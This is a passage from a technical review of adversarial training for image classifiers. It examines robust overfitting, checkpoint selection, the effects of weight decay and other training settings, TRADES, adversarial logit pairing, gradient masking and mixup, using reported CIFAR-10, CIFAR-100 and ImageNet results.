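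Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss of robustness late in training. In the CIFAR-10 run it rose slightly, from 86.1% at the robust peak to 86.6% at the end. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last and finds that the network still correctly classifies many of the images on which it loses robustness, as long as they are not attacked. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which moves the decision boundary closer to the test images but not past them.

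Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of single-step training that can destroy nearly all robustness in one epoch. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one such run. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting appears under the attack used in training and only on images outside the training set.

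Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden cut in learning rate with gradual schedules, but robust accuracy still fell after its peak, and the peak was lower. Standard remedies for overfitting did no better. On a ResNet-18, a smaller network, early stopping at the right epoch gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights gave 47.0%. Combining these remedies with early stopping helped little or not at all, and the one clear exception was adding unlabelled images.

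### How the choice of checkpoint creates a gain

Early stopping means keeping the network from an earlier epoch instead of the last one. TRADES used it from the start, since its published code ended training one epoch after cutting the learning rate. The PGD-AT network used as its baseline trained for all 200 epochs.

Rice and colleagues ran both methods for 200 epochs and measured accuracy under the same PGD-10 attack.

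| Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 |

The best TRADES checkpoint scores 6.4 points higher than the final PGD-AT checkpoint. TRADES leads by only 0.8 points if both methods use their final checkpoints, and trails by 1.8 points if both use their best. A paper can therefore report a large gain from an objective that adds no robustness if it uses the best checkpoint for its own method and the final checkpoint for the baseline.

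Rice and colleagues concluded that early-stopped PGD-AT could match virtually all recent improvements. Under the 20-step attack used for TRADES, it reached 57.7% accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. However, TRADES was the only one of those improvements they retrained, so the broader claim relies on other papers' published scores. The AutoAttack ranking of the time gives the claim some support, since their PGD-AT network scored 53.42%, within half a percentage point of most of the leading methods trained without extra data. But their network was larger than several of the networks it matched.

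The choice of checkpoint still affects conclusions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results at two checkpoints for the method of Robey and colleagues, whose training attack maximises the negative logit margin. At the checkpoint chosen on validation data, the method performs about as well as competing methods. It clearly beats them only at the last checkpoint. This helps anyone who can't monitor robust accuracy during training, but early stopping gives the older methods the same benefit.

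The choice of checkpoint can even change which optimiser scores higher. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that makes each weight matrix's update nearly orthogonal. On a small convolutional network, SGD scored 45.81% and Muon 43.86% at the best checkpoint, but at the last checkpoint SGD scored 41.73% and Muon 43.68%. Muon barely overfitted in this run, but it lost about a point when they trained the network against two threat models at once.

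### Why the choice needs a validation set

Finding the best checkpoint requires measuring robust accuracy on images outside the training set. If researchers use the test images for this, the test no longer measures performance on unseen data. The highest of 200 measured accuracies is likely to be partly due to luck, because the chosen network happens to suit those particular images. The effect of luck can grow as researchers try more checkpoints and settings.

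Rice and colleagues measured the bias from choosing a checkpoint on the test set. They held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the held-out images. Its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. This difference of 0.2 points is small compared with the fall of eight points, which suggests that choosing checkpoints on the test set did not by itself inflate the results of earlier papers by much. However, a bias of that size matters when a new method claims a gain of half a point.

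An accuracy of 53% measured on 1,000 validation images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to find the peak of a curve that later falls by eight points, but not to reliably separate checkpoints that differ by a few tenths of a point. The validation images also need to be attacked, because selecting by clean accuracy would have favoured the overfitted network in the Wide ResNet run.

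### Twenty-one training recipes

Early stopping could not fully explain why PGD-AT had caught up with TRADES, because TRADES also used it. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) identifies several other differences in the code. For example, Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while TRADES used 2 × 10⁻⁴. Weight decay adds a small multiple of each weight to its gradient, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.

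Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training papers. Nine used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. Only two papers, those on TRADES and robust overfitting, used early stopping. Comparing the published networks therefore meant comparing their training settings as well as their methods, even when the architecture was the same.

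They measured the effect of each setting by changing one at a time from a default close to that of Rice and colleagues. The default used batches of 128, SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They scored each run at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives results, in percent, for PGD-AT on WRN-34-10, a Wide ResNet with 34 layers.

| Change from the default | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
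|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Batches of 512 | 86.29 | 50.17 | Not reported |
| Batches of 512, learning rate of 0.4 | 86.47 | 55.49 | Not reported |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00 | 52.54 | 46.52 |
| Evaluation-mode batch normalisation | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| Softplus activation | 86.60 | 56.44 | 52.70 |
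| Training attack stopped early | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |

Robust accuracy differs by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack between the lowest and highest of the three common weight decay values. Clean accuracy hardly changes, which may be why so few people had paid attention to this setting. The timing of overfitting is at most part of the cause. Networks with low weight decay learn faster at first and begin to overfit sooner, so more of them could have already overfitted by the time the learning rate fell. But when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40 instead of 100, just before overfitting began, the networks with low weight decay still ended up less robust. The effect also varies with the training method. In two faster forms of adversarial training, raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added only 1.1 and 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

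**Batch size and learning rate.** Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch. With the number of epochs fixed, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points. Quadrupling the learning rate as well recovered most of the lost accuracy. Batch size can therefore look far more important than it is when the learning rate stays fixed. The learning rate also matters by itself. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached a best robust accuracy of 53.3% with an initial learning rate of 0.1, but only 49.0% with 0.5.

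Models trained with the optimiser Adam, which scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, scored 5.7 points lower under AutoAttack than those trained with SGD. Variants of SGD all scored within about half a point of one another. Pang and colleagues report results for Adam at only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so a poor choice of rate may explain some of the gap.

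Many networks contain **batch normalisation** layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance. In training mode these come from the current batch, and in evaluation mode from a running average recorded during training. The attack also runs the network, and if it does so in training mode, every attack step updates the running average, so half-finished adversarial examples affect the statistics used at test time. Across six architectures, running the attack in evaluation mode instead raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points in either direction. A paper that makes this simple change while introducing a new objective could easily credit the gain in clean accuracy to the objective.

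**Early-stopped attack steps.** Friendly adversarial training halts the attack on each image soon after the network misclassifies it, instead of running all ten steps. Pang and colleagues tried three versions on a ResNet-18. Two of them raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to about 86.5% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.60% and 46.04%. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than a point, from 53.58% to 52.65% and 53.22%. The network trains on weaker adversarial examples and loses robustness that PGD-10 is too weak to measure. On the larger network in the table, clean accuracy likewise rises by 2.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy falls by two.

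Pang and colleagues also found that gradually increasing the learning rate or the perturbation bound at the start of training made little difference. Combining the helpful settings gave less than the sum of their separate gains.

### Separating TRADES from its weight decay

Pang and colleagues trained both PGD-AT and TRADES at two values of weight decay, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the objective from that of weight decay. All four networks below are WRN-34-10 with the same activation function and training-mode normalisation, tested at a perturbation size of 8/255.

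| | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, AutoAttack | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Gain from TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |
| PGD-AT, clean | 86.14 | 86.07 | −0.07 |
| TRADES, clean | 84.50 | 84.04 | −0.46 |

Raising the weight decay increases robust accuracy more than switching from PGD-AT to TRADES does, and it lowers clean accuracy much less. Switching to TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 1.64 points at the lower weight decay and 2.03 at the higher one, about as much as it raises robust accuracy. The gain attributed to TRADES also includes any effect of its training attack, which differs from the one used in PGD-AT.

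Either method can come out ahead in a comparison of these four networks if weight decay isn't matched. TRADES with high weight decay beats PGD-AT with low weight decay by 5.11 points, and a paper might attribute that whole gap to the objective. But PGD-AT wins by 1.25 points when it has the high weight decay and TRADES has the low.

That reversal probably explains Rice and colleagues' result. They ran TRADES from its public code, which uses the lower weight decay, but ran their own PGD-AT with the higher one, and PGD-AT won by 1.8 points under PGD-10. The same mismatch in Pang and colleagues' results gives PGD-AT a lead of 2.0 points under PGD-10. When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES is ahead. So early stopping accounts for most of the large lead originally claimed for TRADES, but the finding that PGD-AT was just as good also depended on an unnoticed difference in weight decay.

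In five repeated runs of TRADES with high weight decay and evaluation-mode normalisation, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If accuracy varies as little under the other settings, both main effects are much larger than chance would explain. The finding that TRADES gains less from weight decay than PGD-AT does is less certain, because it rests on a difference of 0.58 points between single runs.

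The advantage of TRADES also depends on the network. At the higher weight decay, it is 0.45 points on ResNet-18 and 0.96 points on WRN-34-20, which has the same depth as WRN-34-10 but layers twice as wide. The gain from weight decay also varies. The paper's text gives it as about four points for TRADES, but the tabulated gains range from 2.0 to 3.8.

Changing the weight decay returned TRADES, then more than a year old, to the top of the AutoAttack ranking for networks trained without extra data, ahead of newer methods. Those methods might also have improved with a better weight decay, since mismatched settings can hide real gains as well as create false ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because when Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay, at a bound of 0.031, it scored 51.85%, while the network that Zhang and colleagues had released scored 53.08%. The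 original recipe had a shorter training schedule, which may have suited the lower weight decay better.

### Later tests of these findings

Activation functions matter more than the 2020 results suggested. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, which gives it a sharp corner at zero. Softplus rounds off that corner. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus helped small networks more than large ones. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.1 on WRN-34-10.

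Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the function bends. One family they tested is

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is Swish, a common smooth activation, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches ReLU. For an input of −0.5, ReLU gives 0, Swish gives −0.19 and the function with $\alpha = 14$ gives −0.0005. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that relies on data augmentation, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 51.37% with ReLU, 48.08% with Swish and 54.79% with $\alpha = 14$. The function with $\alpha = 14$, which rounds ReLU's corner only slightly, worked best, but Swish is also smooth and did worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone does not help.

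The 3.4-point gain over ReLU may be somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best region among 50 values of $\alpha$ in each of three families, with one run per value. But the three families peaked within 0.3 points of one another, and the same range of curvature worked best on a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100 and with two other training methods, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The proposed explanation, that moderate curvature makes the loss flatter as a function of the weights, has weaker support, because flatness was measured on networks with ordinary rather than adversarial training.

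Activation functions can also affect whether training works at all. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that smooth activations reduced or prevented catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. But the chosen version of Softplus had much lower clean accuracy than ordinary PGD-AT with ReLU, at 74.9% against 82.6%.

Adam-type optimisers have again performed worse than SGD in newer tests. Yan and colleagues report that AdamW reached 39.64% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint on a small convolutional network, where SGD reached 45.81%. AdamW's clean accuracy was also 13 points lower, so poor tuning could explain the gap. They also found SGD ahead of Muon on vision transformers and on ImageNet, which extends the case for SGD beyond the convolutional networks and small images of the 2020 study.

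The evidence on weight decay is narrower, because Pang and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 and warned that their conclusions might not carry over to other datasets. Many later papers have adopted their preferred value, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't test whether the value is best elsewhere. Li and colleagues used it for their PGD-AT baseline and got 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint, close to the 48.51% Pang and colleagues reported at the best checkpoint. The short schedule helps keep the two results close, because it ends ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, before much overfitting can occur.

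Some papers now match training settings across methods. The PGD-AT and TRADES networks in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) share an architecture, a schedule and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, with checkpoints chosen on held-out robust accuracy. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports training its baselines with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay as its new method. Matching settings removes the mismatch behind the TRADES reversal, but it can still favour the new method if the shared values suit it better than they suit the baselines.

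## What does a penalty on the gap between clean and adversarial outputs add?

TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for any change in the network's output when an attack perturbs it. On a Wide ResNet with matched settings, TRADES scored 1.6 points higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was two points lower.

### Splitting the robust error

A network can fail under attack because it was already wrong on the clean image, or because it was right there but wrong at some allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues call the rate of the former the natural error and the rate of the latter the boundary error, since the decision boundary then passes within the attacker's reach:

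$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

In Croce and Hein's tests, the TRADES network had a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of at least 31.8%, compared with 12.9% and 43.1% for the PGD-AT network. TRADES had a higher natural error, which training on clean images could have reduced, but a much lower boundary error. The two networks' training settings also differed.

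Both errors are counts, which give an optimiser no useful gradient, so each needs a smooth stand-in. Cross-entropy serves for the natural error. For the boundary error, take a two-class network with a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class. If the boundary lies within reach of $x$, some allowed $x'$ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), and the product $f(x)f(x')$ is at most zero. Let $\phi$ be a loss that is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss $\max(1-a,0)$. Then, for any $\lambda>0$,

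$$\mathbf{1}[\text{boundary error at } x] \;\le\; \max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

The label has disappeared from the right-hand side, which compares one output with another. For many classes, TRADES uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean output probabilities $p$ and the adversarial ones $q$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

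The strength $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$.

Zhang and colleagues show that their bound is tight for some data distributions, and it was off by less than 0.007 in a test on telling the digit 1 from the digit 3. But that task is easy (robust accuracy was above 99.3%), the theorem covers only two classes, and the practical objective drops a function that the theorem applies to the clean loss. The theory motivates the form of the penalty, but experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty helps on photographs.

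### A different attack

The attack in PGD-AT increases the cross-entropy against the true label, while the attack in TRADES increases the KL divergence from the clean output and does not use the label. At the clean image, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and a sign step would not change the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, whereas Mądry and colleagues start from a random point anywhere in the allowed set.

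The two attacks act very differently on misclassified images. Suppose a network classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog. PGD-AT's attack pushes the output further from "cat", and the weight update pulls it back towards "cat". The TRADES attack pushes the output away from "dog", possibly towards "cat", and the penalty then trains the network to keep predicting "dog". Only the cross-entropy on the clean image trains the network to correct the mistake. MART, a later method that also reweights examples, handles misclassified images differently for this reason. Because the TRADES penalty ignores the label, it can also use unlabelled images.

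### The penalty on one pair of outputs

In the three-class example used earlier for cross-entropy, a perturbation moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.2, 1.5, 0.1), with the true class listed first. The table compares this example with a more confident network whose prediction does not change under the attack.

| | Answer changes | Answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
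| Adversarial probabilities | 0.37, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| TRADES loss with $\beta$ = 6 | 1.49 | 1.97 |
| PGD-AT loss | 0.99 | 0.41 |

In the left column, the three terms of the divergence are 0.385, −0.176 and −0.029. PGD-AT gives the higher loss to the pair with the wrong answer, as it should. TRADES gives the higher loss to the other pair, because its penalty measures lost confidence whether or not the answer changes. A network can therefore reduce the TRADES loss by lowering its confidence on clean images.

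### What raising $\beta$ does

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, work out how the divergence acts on each set of logits. With clean logits $z$ and adversarial logits $z'$,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j}=q_j-p_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j}=p_j\sum_k p_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]$$

For the true class in the left column of the table, these come to −0.29 and +0.27. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it raises the true class's logit on the adversarial image and lowers it on the clean one by almost as much. The clean cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.33 on that same clean logit. With $\beta$ = 1 the two nearly cancel, at −0.07, and the clean logit rises slightly. With $\beta$ = 6 the total is +1.26, and training pushes down the network's confidence in the correct answer on a clean image. (This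 treats the logits as free to move separately, whereas in a real network they share weights.)

The measured effect has the direction this predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several strengths and attacked them with PGD-20.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
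| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As the penalty weight increases, each point of robustness gained sacrifices much more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 increases accuracy under attack by 3.5 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.8, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the first by 0.4 and lowers the second by 1.2. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

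In a constructed example, inputs lie on a line and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$, so every input is within $\epsilon$ of an input with the other label. A classifier that is always right on clean inputs is wrong on all of them under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. As $\beta$ grows, the TRADES solution moves from the first classifier to the second.

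Raising $\beta$ increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so a new method that does the same may be no better than TRADES with a larger $\beta$. To show an improvement, it has to beat TRADES on robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy, or improve both. TRADES appeared to improve both over PGD-AT. With $\beta$ = 1, a Wide ResNet reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. But robust overfitting had probably weakened that baseline, so the comparison doesn't establish a gain from the penalty.

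### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) penalised nearly the same gap a year before TRADES. The method trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and adds to the loss a multiple of the squared difference between the two sets of logits. For the logits (2, 1, 0) and (1.2, 1.5, 0.1), the squared difference is 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.90. When the network is confident, squared difference and KL divergence can give very different penalties. For (30, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0), the squared difference is 100, but the divergence is practically zero because both give the first class a probability of almost 1.

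On ImageNet, with perturbations bounded by 16/255, reported accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% for the paper's own adversarial training baseline to 27.9% with pairing. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce one particular wrong class, and none took more than ten steps. On street-view house numbers, the gain was only 2.5 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the adversarial logit pairing code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of images to the class the attacker had chosen. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, so adversarial examples still existed but PGD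 needed more steps to find them.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that their published numbers came from other networks, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that the broken network had learned to classify from clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues trained both versions, and the table gives accuracy in percent at a bound of 16/255, under PGD with ten steps and under the lowest result from 100 restarts of 400 steps. The Tiny ImageNet attacks are targeted, so results are not comparable across datasets.

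| Images in the cross-entropy loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 10 steps | 100 × 400 steps | Tiny ImageNet, clean | 10 steps | 100 × 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with pairing | 71.5 | 23.6 | 10.7 | 53.5 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| All adversarial | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
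| All adversarial, with pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

The pairing penalty adds three or four points when training uses an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, even under the strong attack. When all the training images are adversarial, it adds nothing measurable, and on Tiny ImageNet it lowers clean accuracy by four points. Each score comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about one point, so the smaller differences mean little. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains that remain under the strong attack are real robustness or come from the same distortion in the loss surface.

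As a control, Kannan and colleagues also penalised the logit difference between random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes, with noise added to the inputs. To their surprise, this gave high robust accuracy without any adversarial examples in training. Mosbach and colleagues later trained a network with this method on handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 62.4% under the default PGD attack, but 4.1% under a stronger version with more steps, larger steps and 10,000 restarts.

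### Why did TRADES hold up better?

Both methods penalise the gap between clean and adversarial outputs, but the ImageNet network had almost no robustness left, while the original TRADES network lost only about three points under AutoAttack.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that logit pairing, as they analyse it, minimises the classification loss on clean images, unlike the objective of Mądry and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES does the same. Their other objection, that Kannan and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks against targeted attacks, has more support. Such attacks push towards one chosen class and don't train the network to resist the others. Mosbach and colleagues found that training with untargeted attacks gave better robustness, and their table of results also fits this objection. The version closest to TRADES, which classifies clean images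 and pairs the logits, was about as robust as adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but its robustness collapsed on Tiny ImageNet, where the training attack targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. However, the datasets also differ in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise two other differences. Their attack maximises the same quantity that the penalty reduces, while logit pairing finds its adversarial image with the ordinary classification loss and may miss the image with the largest logit gap. Their theorem also supports their choice of divergence but doesn't cover the squared difference used in logit pairing. No experiment in these papers changed only one of these features, so the training attack is only the best-supported candidate. The threat models also differed in difficulty, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the bound there was twice as large.

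### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES can also produce a network that looks robust but isn't. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta$ = 3, batches of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed between runs. The table compares two of these runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Regular run | Unstable run |
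|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PGD-10 | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| Square | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| AutoAttack | 20.3 | 10.4 |

Anyone choosing between these runs by clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy would pick the one with half the robustness. The Square attack reveals the problem because it lowers that run's accuracy more than PGD does. Li and colleagues call a run unstable when its PGD-10 accuracy exceeds its Square accuracy by at least eight points, and seven of their ten seeds met that definition.

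The number of unstable runs out of ten depended heavily on the settings:

| Learning rate and batch size | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 3 | $\beta$ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, batches of 512 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, batches of 256 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.1, batches of 128 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.05, batches of 128 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01, batches of 128 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Instability was much less common on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at $\beta$ = 1 and none at 3 or 6. Most published training also lowers the learning rate partway through. When Li and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, all three runs at $\beta$ = 1 remained unstable, but none at 3 or 6 did. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe with $\beta$ = 6 therefore looks fairly safe. The network that Zhang and colleagues released also shows no sign of the problem, because the Square attack was weaker against it than the gradient-based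 attacks were.

PGD-10 accuracy is most misleading when someone lowers $\beta$ to recover clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 runs with a falling learning rate, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 1 raised average clean accuracy from 55.7% to 62.7%. PGD-10 accuracy fell only from 29.4% to 28.8%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 24.4% to 4.8%.

Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the penalty itself. The attack raises the divergence between the clean and adversarial outputs, while the weight update lowers it. The network can reduce this divergence by making the loss surface too rugged for the attack to find effective perturbations. In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones, so the perturbations were helping. When the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked but that of the cross-entropy term did not. This is good evidence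 that the KL term is involved, though most of it comes from a single seed. The explanation doesn't account for why masking was most common at the smallest $\beta$, since a larger $\beta$ should strengthen the incentive to defeat the attack.

Some runs recovered without help, after an update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. The proposed remedy is meant to trigger such a recovery. After each epoch, it uses the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set. A value near zero means that the attack has converged. If the value exceeds a threshold, the next epoch begins with ten batches of noisy images, and the training code does not save the flagged checkpoint as the best one. On seeds that had been unstable, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with regular runs, and PGD-10 accuracy fell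 from 27.6% to 24.5%. Excluding flagged checkpoints may account for part of this improvement. Checking each candidate checkpoint with Square would be a cruder safeguard.

Li and colleagues conclude that plain TRADES is not a fully reliable baseline on problems with many classes. This conclusion seems too strong for $\beta$ = 6, but the concern is reasonable for comparisons at lower values of $\beta$. An unstable baseline scores about ten points too low under AutoAttack, which would make almost any new method look like a large improvement.

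### Changing the divergence

The gradients that Cui and colleagues derived can also guide changes to the penalty. They prove that training on the KL divergence is equivalent to training on the sum of two simpler losses. The first moves the clean logits until the differences between them match the differences between the adversarial logits. It weights each squared mismatch by the clean probabilities of the two classes involved. The second is a cross-entropy loss that moves the adversarial logits, using the clean output as a soft label.

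In their revised loss, the squared term now moves the adversarial logits as well as the clean ones. Its weights also draw on information about the whole class, because weights based only on a misclassified image would be misleading. The first change matters most in distillation, where a small network learns from a fixed larger one and the squared term would otherwise have no effect. In adversarial training, the term already moves the clean logits without this change.

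Cui and colleagues report the highest robustness on the RobustBench ranking at the time, with CIFAR-100 as their main example. The ranking uses AutoAttack, so masking like that seen in logit pairing is unlikely to explain the result. But the competing networks also differ in data augmentation and synthetic images, and the ranking doesn't show whether there is a gain at equal clean accuracy. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same equivalence, and the test for a gain at equal clean accuracy applies to its version too.

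*D2R* (2025) uses KL divergence and squared error to compare the network's outputs with those of a guide, a second network trained alongside it. The divergence is meant to capture differences in the shape of the distributions, and the squared error their overall deviation. Adding a guide also changes the target and the amount of computation, so only a comparison that keeps the guide and replaces the divergence could show that the combined loss caused a gain under AutoAttack. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* adds a term unrelated to entropy or KL divergence to the weight updates of PGD-AT and TRADES. Since this leaves the original penalty in place, an experiment could set $\beta$ so that TRADES alone has the same clean accuracy as TRADES with the extra term, and then test whether the term still helps.

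### Letting the output change

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) question whether the output should stay the same. They argue that a network's internal response should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the final answer stays correct.

They began with an experiment on CIFAR-10 images near the decision boundary, defined as those that a tenth of the usual perturbation could push into the wrong class. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, but for these images only, they cut the attack to a tenth of its strength or removed it. Robust accuracy barely changed, and clean accuracy improved when the attack strength was chosen well. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. If this holds up, adversarial training sacrifices some clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

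Their method uses a smaller perturbation for the boundary images and adds a new consistency penalty. It makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and blends the two adversarial images. The penalty compares the network's output on this blend with its outputs on the two clean copies, blended in the same proportions. TRADES instead compares the outputs on a single adversarial image and its clean original.

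Wang and colleagues claim higher clean and robust accuracy than four standard baselines on three datasets. Changing $\beta$ alone could not improve both, so the claim would meet the test of equal clean accuracy if the robust gain is real. The attack used to measure that gain matters a great deal, because friendly adversarial training also weakened some perturbations, and PGD-10 failed to detect much of the resulting loss in robustness.

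## Do mixup and soft labels make adversarially trained classifiers more robust?

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Unlike the output penalties of TRADES, which change neither the images nor the labels, mixup changes both, so a gain could come from the mixed images or from the softer labels. Training with mixup but no adversarial examples gives almost no protection against PGD. When adversarial examples are included, the largest reported gains depend on soft labels and shrink under a different attack.

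### Blending two images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random and combine them:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{t}=\lambda t_i+(1-\lambda)t_j$$

Mixup draws the weight $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha$ = 1, every value is equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most values are close to 0 or 1, so most blends closely resemble one of the two images.

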